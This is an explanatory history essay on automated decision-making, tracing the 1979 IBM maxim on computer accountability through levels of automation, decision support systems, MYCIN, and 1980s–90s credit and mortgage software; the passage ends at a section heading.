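# From software that advises to software that acts: the decline of the rule that a computer must never make a management decision

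## The 1979 maxim and the difference between advising, deciding and acting

Automated decision-making means letting software make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or refund a purchase. For decades, most organisations used computers to inform such decisions but left staff to make them. Many now also run AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through other programs. Arguments about how much software should be allowed to do often return to a maxim that people attribute to a 1979 IBM training course: "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..."

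### Where the maxim comes from

In *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison gathered what people know about the page. A Twitter account called @bumblebike posted a photograph of it in February 2017 (on the 17th, according to the blog post *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility*, 2023) and later confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979. In December 2021 the same account reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, and that the IBM retirees' club had almost no members left of the right age to ask. Jonty Wareing, who had also been looking for the source, wrote to IBM's corporate archives. An archivist replied that he had searched the collection several times without finding the presentation. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, which could explain why the archive has no copy.

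Viewers who enlarged the photographs have made out words from other pages showing through the paper. In one list, headed "The computer mandate", a computer has whatever authority its surroundings grant it, the responsibility to perform as its programmer directed, and an accountability of "none whatsoever". Another list includes "computer as manager" among several travesties. These fragments make a hoax less likely, but they do not show who wrote the page, for which audience, or whether anyone at IBM followed it. The page is an unarchived training page and does not prove what company policy was.

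IBM nonetheless published an article on its website in January 2025, Doug Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, that opens with the maxim's two sentences. It credits them to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", a more definite attribution than the evidence supports. The article then departs from the maxim. It advises businesses to keep people involved, which could mean requiring staff approval before the software acts or only reviewing its decisions now and then, and it concludes that "there's no hard-and-fast line".

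### The argument and its missing premise

The maxim leaves out a premise. Its first sentence says that computers cannot answer for their decisions, and its second forbids them to make management decisions. The second follows from the first if we add that whoever makes a management decision must be able to answer for it. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes a recent version of the same reasoning. On the view it reviews, one purpose of human supervision is to handle decisions with social and legal weight, which "require a morally accountable party, which cannot be the system itself".

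The argument does not depend on how well computers decide. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, who works from the maxim in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, stresses that even the most accurate system will sometimes err, and then someone has to answer for the error. The surviving page does not define a "management decision", so it is unclear whether the maxim covers the many small choices, such as whether to give a refund, that a manager would normally delegate to a clerk.

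One of three ways to resist the conclusion is to deny that computers are beyond accountability. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that software can be accountable without being morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). They compared software to a dog, which can do damage or save a life and whose owner can correct it, though few people think it morally responsible. People can likewise modify or delete software that behaves badly. The proposal works only if accountability does not require a justification, since a dog cannot give one when it is corrected. Other philosophers object that punishing a computer makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

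Someone can accept the first premise but reject the hidden one, and hold that some decisions need nobody to answer for them as long as the results are good enough or the victims of mistakes are compensated. The usual example is routine lending. Goetze grants that a loan decision based on a credit score could run in much the same way whether a person or a computer made it. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, counts such loans as low-stakes cases, where the worst outcome is that the borrower defaults. But that is the worst outcome for the lender, and an applicant whom the software wrongly turns down may see the stakes differently and will want somebody to complain to.

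The remaining reply is that a person answers for whatever the computer does. This view accepts that computers are unaccountable but changes the hidden premise, so that someone must answer for every management decision, though not necessarily whoever made it. The maxim's prohibition then no longer follows. In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson made an argument that supports this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argued that computers would do nothing if people didn't design, install, start and instruct them, so treating computers as independent moral agents draws attention away from those people.

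It can be hard to decide who is responsible when a computer causes harm. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Some philosophers go further and say that complex software can create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Pearce raises a similar concern from a business perspective, observing that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

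### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

The blog post that dates the photograph misquotes the page in its caption, with "responsible" in place of "accountable". The two are easy to confuse because they overlap with each other and with liability. An everyday accident shows how the three differ.

Suppose a bakery's delivery van rolls down a hill and knocks down a neighbour's wall because the driver forgot the handbrake. The driver is morally responsible, which means it is fitting to blame him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, and he meets them all: his conduct caused the damage, he could have foreseen it, and he was free to act otherwise. The manager who runs the deliveries is accountable, which means she has a duty to explain and justify her decisions, such as hiring this driver and skipping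 his training, to the bakery's owner. The owner can judge her explanation and impose consequences. The bakery is liable, which means it has a legal duty to pay for the wall. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work.

If the driver did set the handbrake, and it failed because of a defect nobody could have discovered, then nobody is to blame. The manager still owes the owner an account of how she looks after the van, and the law may still require the bakery or the van's manufacturer to pay. Lawyers call a duty to pay without fault strict liability. Goetze recalls that in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it for software developers, on the model of companies that make hazardous materials.

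The maxim concerns accountability, which Goetze illustrates with a loan application. If a human adviser turns down an applicant, the applicant can ask for reasons, dispute them, and take the matter to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. A conventional lending program accepts only the inputs its designers included, so if it has no field for student status, the applicant cannot raise it. Part of this complaint has since weakened. Tsamados and colleagues describe how people now instruct AI models in ordinary language, and such a model can take in an objection and reply with reasons. Imposing consequences on software is harder, because although a bank can retrain it or switch it off, no regulator can fine it or take away its licence to practise.

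### Recommending, deciding and acting

The maxim forbids a computer to decide, but allows it to recommend and, read strictly, to act. Recommending means presenting an option to someone who can still choose another. Deciding means settling which option will take effect, and acting means carrying it out. Payroll software acts without deciding when it transfers wages that a manager has set. A scoring program that rejects a loan application decides, even if a clerk types the letter.

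In 1979, the same year as the IBM page, the philosopher James Moor published a paper on which decisions computers should never make. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the process of advising, deciding and acting more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Ben Shneiderman sets these out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Decision support systems, which companies sold to managers in the 1970s, cover the first two stages and may suggest an action at the third, but leave the choice to the manager. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers give to AI, still separates deciding from acting. It sorts developers' tasks on a five-level scale according to who decides and who acts, and at the top level the AI does both.

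### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) published a more detailed scale a year before the date on the IBM page. Their report from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Engineers could not yet build a robot that would do such work unaided, but an operator could give a computer short parts of the work and watch it carry them out. In one system under development at the laboratory, the computer could unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the pull met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again; if not, the job was done. The operator could halt everything at any moment with a stop button.

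It would be odd to call that arrangement either manual or fully automatic. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and William Verplank had proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and had never intended them as guidance for designers. The ten levels, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, come to this in paraphrase:

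| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | does everything up to the handover |
| 2 | helps by working out the options | chooses among them |
| 3 | helps to work out the options and suggests one | may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | selects an action | carries it out or does not |
| 5 | selects an action and carries it out after approval | approves or refuses |
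| 6 | selects an action and announces it well in advance | has time to stop it |
| 7 | does the whole job and then reports | learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | does the whole job and reports only on request | learns of it by asking |
| 9 | does the whole job and decides what to report | learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to report | may never learn of it |

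Up to level 5, nothing happens without a person's approval, so someone who reads the maxim literally could accept all five levels. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless a person objects.

A refund request shows the difference between advising, deciding and acting. A customer writes to a shop that an $80 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but its software mistakenly counts from the order date and marks the request as two days late.

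At level 3 the software lists a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and suggests the refusal. The clerk looks up the delivery date, sees the mistake and issues the refund. She can prevent any wrong outcome, because nothing reaches the customer until she has chosen and acted herself.

At level 5 the software has written the refusal and will send it when the clerk clicks "approve". She can still prevent the mistake if she checks the refusal first. A known weakness of this arrangement, called a human in the loop, is that operators tend to trust a system more, and to set aside their own judgement, the longer it has performed well, as Tsamados and colleagues observe. A clerk with two hundred requests to clear may approve them all unread, in which case her review changes nothing.

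At level 6, the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it. She can prevent the mistake only if she is at her desk, notices the message and acts in time.

At level 7 the clerk reads on Monday that the software refused the claim on Saturday, too late to prevent the refusal. She can still reverse it, apologise, and have someone correct the date rule before the next customer writes. How much this helps depends on the action. A shop can easily undo a mistaken refusal, but it may not be able to recover money it has sent to a fraudster. At levels 8 to 10 even the repair depends on somebody asking what the software did, or on what the software reports.

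The scale shows who could have stopped the refusal but not who is responsible for it, which could be the clerk, the manager who chose level 7 or the company that wrote the date rule. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, reviewed criticisms of levels of automation, including that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", as quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Newer scales for AI agents still use levels but define them by the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, these roles range from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses those levels to assess risk and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

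Shneiderman objects to the ladder itself. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a single scale can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control, and he proposes measuring the two separately so that designers can aim for high levels of both. Along these lines, the shop could let the software pay any refund under $100 at once, send every larger claim and every proposed refusal to a clerk, and give the manager a switch that stops all payments. Most customers would then get their money without a person reviewing the request, and the software could not have turned down the owner of the broken lamp.

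## Computers as advisers, 1950s to 1979

Sheridan and Verplank devised their ten levels for underwater vehicles. By then, writers on management had been arguing for about twenty years over which office decisions to hand to a computer. Many of the largest American firms began automating payrolls and other routine paperwork in the late 1950s, and some researchers expected computers to do much more. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the American research institute RAND, argued that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

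### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument in his 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*. He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. The procedure need not involve a computer, since a clerk who follows a rulebook also makes programmed decisions. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, unclear or important enough to need its own treatment, so people must rely on their general problem-solving ability. Simon saw these as two ends of a continuum. He also divided decision-making into three phases: intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out the possible actions) and choice.

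In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) illustrate a fully programmed decision with warehouse restocking. Suppose a firm uses 1,000 of a certain part each year, pays $20 in paperwork and delivery for every order, and spends $4 a year to store one part. In the intelligence phase, the firm checks whether stock has fallen below a set level. In the design phase, it calculates how many parts to order with the economic order quantity formula, which is the square root of (2 × yearly demand × cost per order ÷ yearly storage cost per part). Here the formula gives 100 parts per order. At that size the firm spends $200 a year on placing orders and $200 on storage, and any other size would cost more in total. The choice phase needs no thought, because the formula gives a single answer.

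Simon expected computers to take over more than programmed decisions. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by the forecast in 1964, according to the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two business professors at the University of Chicago, wrote in 1958 that by the 1980s computers would have taken over middle managers' decisions and most of those managers would be gone. Around 1960, it was not yet settled that computers would advise managers rather than replace them.

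### The information system that nobody built

A less threatening idea came from the "systems men", the corporate staff who designed forms and office procedures. Thomas Haigh, writing in the *Business History Review* in 2001, traces the phrase "management information system" to a small conference in 1959. It meant a single computer system that would give every manager in a firm all the information he needed, accurately and on time, while managers went on making the decisions. James Gallagher, who published the first book on the subject in 1961, thought that a system able to run a business automatically was not in sight, but that one able to keep its managers completely informed was "perfectly possible of achievement".

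Haigh argues that the idea spread partly because it served the people who promoted it. The systems men wanted to advise executives instead of supervising clerks, and manufacturers wanted to sell larger computers. Some promoters treated the lack of measurable savings as a virtue, because the benefits would appear in the quality of management as a whole.

Haigh found no record of any major company completing such a system in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1966 the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers. All were reportedly working on objectives for a "total" system, but none had an immediate plan to connect its separate programs. Managers were poor at specifying what they needed to know. Programs that shared files broke when somebody changed a file's format, and the hardware was too weak in any case. Many firms settled for adding bulky statistical printouts to their existing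 systems.

Gorry and Scott Morton thought the plan would have disappointed managers even if the technology had worked. People who set a company's long-term strategy need broad, approximate information, much of it from outside the firm, and cannot get it by adding up warehouse records. They thought most managers already had enough information but lacked a good way of working with it, such as a model that would show how a change in price might affect sales.

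### Decision support systems

In 1964 Michael Scott Morton was a doctoral student at Harvard and a teaching assistant to John Dearden, a leading critic of the all-embracing information system. Scott Morton recalled in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007) that Dearden published an article in which he argued, in essence, that managers should never use computers for any management purpose. Scott Morton disagreed strongly and set out to test the claim at Westinghouse, where three managers met each month to plan the production of washing machines and dryers. He gave them a screen and a light pen, connected by modem to a pair of Univac computers, so that they could use a model to work through the plan, though they still set the schedule themselves.

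He called this a management decision system, but two colleagues had founded a company of that name and he wanted a term that covered people other than managers, so he changed it to "decision support system". Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* dates the term's first appearance in print to Gorry and Scott Morton's 1971 article. Their framework renamed Simon's two kinds of decision "structured" and "unstructured" and concentrated on the semi-structured ones between them, where people can write exact rules for some of the three phases but not for all. The computer would handle the phases with rules, and the manager the rest.

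Peter Keen and Scott Morton published a textbook on decision support in 1978. They defined it as the use of computers to assist managers with semi-structured tasks, to "support, rather than replace, managerial judgement", and to make decisions more effective, which they distinguished from making them more efficient. Jarvis quotes this definition in *Decision Support Systems*, a survey for the US Army from about the same time.

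A manager may be kept in charge of a decision because a computer cannot make it well, or because people think a computer should not make it at all. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, allowed for both reasons, writing that such systems are for cases where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". But the founders of the field relied mainly on the first. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, recommended computer support for decisions that were too ambiguous to automate but that a manager could make better with help than by intuition alone, and his argument did not involve accountability.

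Scott Morton's own example, chess, shows how such a reason can stop being valid. No program of the time could challenge a good player, so he proposed using the computer as an aid. It would supply great openings from the past, point out obvious moves and pitfalls in the middle of the game, and take over the endgame. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Gorry and Scott Morton had expected similar shifts in business. They wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves over time, and that once people understand a decision well enough, they can let the system take care of it. They thought managers would still have plenty to do, because ten more problems were waiting for every one solved.

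### MYCIN

Medicine provided a test of what happens when a computer adviser is as good as the experts. In 1972 doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for patients with serious bacterial infections. Doctors often must start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, and many are not infection specialists.

The program's knowledge consisted of rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) reports that there were more than 200. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a violet dye in a standard laboratory test), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus.

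MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it needed a list of likely organisms, so it searched for rules that identified organisms and checked whether each rule's conditions held. If another rule could settle a condition, the program checked that rule's conditions too. If no rule could, it displayed a question and the doctor typed an answer. Each rule also carried a number for the strength of its evidence, with 1 meaning certainty. The streptococcus rule carried 0.7. If a separate rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, the program added 0.4 of the remaining 0.3, which gave 0.82. Once it had the list, the program searched for drugs that would cover the likely organisms and suit the patient's allergies and kidney function.

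The program could use the same chain of rules to explain its questions and conclusions. If a doctor asked why it was asking about headaches, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply. After a recommendation, she could ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. If one of them relied on a blood sample she knew was contaminated, she could discount the advice.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten varied and difficult cases from a county hospital's records, and the researchers wrote a detailed summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment using only these summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received. In an earlier trial,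 the judges had known which advice came from the computer, which made the results harder to interpret. This time, eight specialists from other institutions judged the ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

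| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
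| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the result is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it surpassed them. The hospital's own doctors also never missed a treatable organism, but they did this by prescribing heavily. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. The study covered only ten cases, and because the prescribers worked from written summaries, it tested the choice of treatment but not the examination of patients.

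The judges also disagreed with one another. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four judges had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. Across all ten cases, the judges rejected more than 40% of the specialists' prescriptions.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, whether it would help patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. Its developers later concluded that good advice was not enough. They had paid too little attention to how doctors work, and a consultation required typing answers to a long series of questions at a terminal. They reused MYCIN's underlying structures in ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, but revised them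 extensively to overcome the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic. The maxim would not have prevented a hospital from using MYCIN, since a doctor always made the final decision.

### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Some critics thought that certain decisions should stay with people however well computers performed. The best known was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he conceded that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. He argued that nobody should give them such tasks, because they would reach even their correct answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be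 willing to accept". He thought a computer was an outsider to human concerns, as a foreigner can be to another culture, but completely and permanently.

Moor's paper is partly an answer to Weizenbaum. Moor first argues that computers do make decisions, and not only in the sense that a coin toss does. His example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. It looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of their features, and adjusted the weights as it gained experience, until it beat a human champion. Moor also answers the objection that people make the decisions and merely use the computer to do so. He says this confuses the ability to make a decision with the power to make it. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only the elected president has the power. Voters use the president to make decisions for them, and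 the president is still a decision maker. People can likewise delegate power, and with it control, to a computer.

Moor thinks evidence should determine whether a computer is competent to make a decision. Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of results is enough, and the bettor's reasons are unnecessary. Where standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, the record is less useful and the reasons matter more. Moor puts MYCIN nearer the fuzzy end because experts disagree about the right treatment, and he points out that doctors could assess it by its explanations. He does not predict that a computer will one day support a legal ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but he sees no proof that this is impossible. He also argues that an outsider can be competent. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than any of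 its members can, and a computer that never has an infection may still be very competent to make decisions about infections.

Moor has the stronger argument on medicine. MYCIN's "bases" were rules that its builders drew from experienced specialists, and a doctor could read and accept them, so Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily" is too strong. The courtroom is a harder case, because a defendant could grant that a program sentences as wisely as a judge and still deny that it should have the power to sentence her, just as a citizen may object to a wise president whom nobody elected. Moor accepts in passing that there may be good reasons to withhold power from a competent outsider, but he does not pursue them. The passage he quotes from Weizenbaum does not pursue them either, and calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. The maxim offers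 the reason missing from both. If whoever passes sentence must answer for it, competence does not qualify a computer to do so. France's 1978 data law placed a related restriction on court decisions.

### The rules Moor rejected and the one he kept

Moor then considers three general limits on computers, which he calls "dubious maxims", and offers a counterexample to each.

One possible rule would bar computers from any decision that people want to make themselves. This has some appeal, since a computer that chose which shoe you put on first would make life worse for no benefit. But doctors might want to keep making diagnoses that a computer could make far better, and then the lives saved by using the computer would outweigh the doctors' preference.

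Another proposed rule would bar computers from making decisions that people make more competently. Moor replies that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that it may be right to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people from doing it.

The most plausible of the three would bar computers from decisions that people cannot override. Moor imagines a world in which computers drive cars and deaths fall substantially, but accidents soar whenever a passenger takes over. He argues that it would then be better to prevent passengers from overriding the computer.

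The driving example is persuasive about passengers, but it does not refute every version of the rule. Even if nobody inside a car could take the wheel, a manufacturer or a regulator could keep the power to withdraw the cars. They might well need that power, because a good accident record from ordinary roads would not show how the cars behave in a flood. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck quotes, observed that we expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations that its programmer anticipated.

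Moor keeps only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them. People judge every other decision by these, and they want computers to serve people, so letting a computer put its own welfare above human welfare would defeat the purpose. Moor thinks people lose little by this prohibition, because they rarely change their basic goals.

Moor's prohibition may reach further than he supposed. In the penicillin dispute, the judges disagreed about whether to add a second drug before the organism was known. Adding one lowers the risk of leaving an infection untreated but exposes the patient to more side effects. Any program that chooses between these treatments relies on a judgment about which harm matters more. In MYCIN, that judgment came from the specialists behind its rules, so Moor could say that people had made it. Samuel's program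 set its own weights, which did no harm because they all served the single aim of winning at checkers. A program that adjusted its own weights while choosing treatments or allocating a hospital's beds would be closer to deciding what matters more. To enforce the prohibition, someone would have to find such choices in the software and make them deliberately.

Moor agrees with the maxim's first sentence. He writes that computers can cause outcomes but are not legally or morally responsible for them, and that "one cannot sue a computer". He concludes that people have a continuing responsibility to ask what exactly the computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why, given our values, it is better to use a computer than a person in the case at hand. He does not conclude that computers must make no important decisions. He imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer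 has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Asking Moor's questions would reveal that executives had made the decision.

Moor assigns this duty to "humans" in general, without saying whether it falls on the programmer, the executive who buys the system or the official who permits it. He also expects economic incentives to discourage people from asking, and he proposes nothing to counteract them. The duty is easy to neglect because it belongs to everyone and costs money to perform.

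### When there is no time to intervene

Staying responsible for a machine also requires time to intervene. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this problem in a 1960 article in *Science* on the moral and technical consequences of automation. He warned that a machine may act so quickly and irreversibly that people cannot gather the facts and step in before it has finished, so they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. His point applies even to machines that people fully understand and are entitled to switch off. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer at level 6 leaves a person time to stop an action, but that time can shrink to nothing even if the written procedure does not change.

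David Johnson and Arthur Kobler made the point about weapons, also in *Science*, a few years later. Burck reports that they feared military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgements would have no time to make them. They also worried that a computer's neat, unhesitating answers would tempt people to give up responsibility even when they had time to think. Burck considered the case one-sided. He wrote that businesses owned most computers, and that smarter competitors would easily beat a firm that surrendered its judgement to a machine. But if the machine is usually right and much cheaper, a firm that pauses to check it may lose business, which is the kind of economic pressure that worried Moor.

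### What computers already decided in the 1970s

Companies had already handed many decisions over to computers. Scott Morton reported in 1978 that very few computer systems made decisions about strategy or the general control of a business, but that almost every firm had some that made day-to-day operating decisions. Computers ran refineries and balanced production lines, a task that had belonged to managers and supervisors. In large companies with fast-moving trade, they applied rules to decide whether a customer could buy on credit. The American armed forces used them to assign people to jobs. Scott Morton described these systems as replacing the human decision maker and did not treat them as controversial. Jarvis thought that by the early 1970s computers had "about reached" saturation point in taking over human decisions, and that interest in decision support grew out of the resulting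 slowdown.

Computers therefore served as advisers only for decisions that nobody yet knew how to automate, which were mostly those of senior people. Textbook vocabulary helped to hide this limit. Jarvis quotes Keen and Scott Morton's view that structured decisions "do not involve a manager", because a firm understands them well enough to give them to clerks or a computer. By this definition, a credit check is not a management decision, and a computer that refuses a customer credit does not break the maxim. If "management decision" had this meaning on the IBM page, the maxim would cover fewer decisions each time a firm wrote down the rules for another one. According to Gorry and Scott Morton, the person who decided when to reorder stock had once been a well-paid middle manager whose skill could greatly affect profits. By 1971 a formula made the decision, and for standard items it did better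 on average than most people.

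## Software that lends and trades, 1980s to 2012

By 1971 a formula was reordering warehouse stock, and in the 1980s and 1990s software took over many consumer lending decisions. Card companies and mortgage lenders made the same kind of decision many thousands of times, and experienced staff could state most of the rules they used. Lenders also learn in time which borrowers repaid, so they can check the software by comparing its past decisions with the results instead of reviewing each case.

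### From advice to approval at American Express

By the late 1980s computers approved most American Express card purchases without human review. Employees called authorizers handled the rest, typically purchases by cardholders who had left earlier charges unpaid or purchases whose size or frequency suggested fraud. In 1988 the company gave the authorizers an expert system, a program that, like MYCIN, applies rules drawn from human specialists.

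*Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes how this program, the Authorizer's Assistant, worked. It collected the cardholder's past transactions and other records, and it could supply polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then assessed the cardholder's creditworthiness and recommended approving or declining the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the recommendation, with a short statement of the company policy that justified each one. In testing, the program handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, compared with an average of 85% for human authorizers, and it was usually much faster. Kingston does not explain how American Express decided which answers were correct, so it is hard to know how far to trust the comparison.

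The program also lacked common sense. Unlike an authorizer on the telephone, it could not draw conclusions from the name of the shop or restaurant, or make allowances for a customer who explained, in Kingston's example, that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby.

By 1992 the program settled some of the difficult charges itself and passed the others to authorizers with a recommendation, according to *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992). *AI at AmEx*, a trade column of the time in Dr. Dobb's, credited it with doing the work of 700 authorizers and saving tens of millions of dollars. *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) reports that the program had run around the clock since 1988 and that the whole system contained about 35,000 rules.

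In 1991, American Express added a second program, the Credit Assistant, to help analysts review accounts that the company's statistical models had flagged as risky. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to settle a case. The new program gathered the information in one transaction and recommended an action, from reviewing the account again in several weeks to cancelling the card. It also applied each state's law on debt collection, since a step legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

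Managers had a control panel for this program. Dzierzanowski and colleagues explain that if the number of cases was unexpectedly high, a manager could let the program resolve certain cases without an analyst. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that would move those cases from about level 3, where the computer suggests an action, to about level 7, where people learn of the action afterwards. The reason for the change was a backlog, though the program was no more accurate on busy days and the cases mattered just as much to the cardholders. A supervisor could still ask the manager to justify the setting she had chosen, but that is a different duty from justifying what happened to any one account.

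### Mortgages

In the early 1990s American lenders still judged most mortgage applications by hand. An employee called an underwriter compared each application with guidelines from the lender and from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had set up to buy mortgages from lenders. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes the strain on lenders, which had to expand their underwriting staff quickly whenever homeowners rushed to refinance.

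Countrywide, a large lender, began using its own expert system, CLUES, in February 1993. Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995), in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, explain that CLUES used selected information from the application, the credit report and the property appraisal. If it approved the loan, nobody reviewed the application further and Countrywide paid out the money. If it did not, a human underwriter took over. Two years later, CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. Its builders had derived the rules by observing expert underwriters. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, Countrywide mainly wanted to handle more loans per employee and did not intend to change its lending standards.

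CLUES could approve a loan but not refuse one. Countrywide left refusals to underwriters, so a person could explain the decisions that customers were most likely to dispute.

Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector in February 1995. The program used statistical models to predict how a loan would perform from the record of similar loans, rather than copying experts. *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002), from ALTA, the trade association for title insurers, records that the program evaluated 38,248 loans in its first year. For most ordinary applications it returned either "accept" or "caution", and an underwriter could still approve a "caution" loan by hand. Freddie Mac advertised "consistency and accuracy no human underwriter can match", according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*.

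Fannie Mae released its rival, Desktop Underwriter, in June 1995. McDonald, Pepe and colleagues (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*, write that the company aimed to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and the processing time from eight weeks to five days. They also say the program reduced discrimination by removing subjective reasoning from the decision. Whether it did depends on the rules, since a standard applied to everyone may still put some groups at a disadvantage.

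Senator Carol Moseley-Braun of Illinois raised this concern with Freddie Mac. American Banker's *Freddie* reports that the company replied by citing the performance of loans it had bought in 1994, which it argued showed that Loan Prospector graded risk accurately for borrowers of every income, racial and ethnic group. Checking many loans together can reveal a bias that nobody would find by reading single files. But this check covered only loans that lenders had made, so it could not show whether the people they turned away would have repaid. It also did not explain to applicants why they had received a "caution". Unlike MYCIN's rules, which a doctor could read, Loan Prospector's were a trade secret that even the lenders using it could not inspect.

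### What the new rules did to lending

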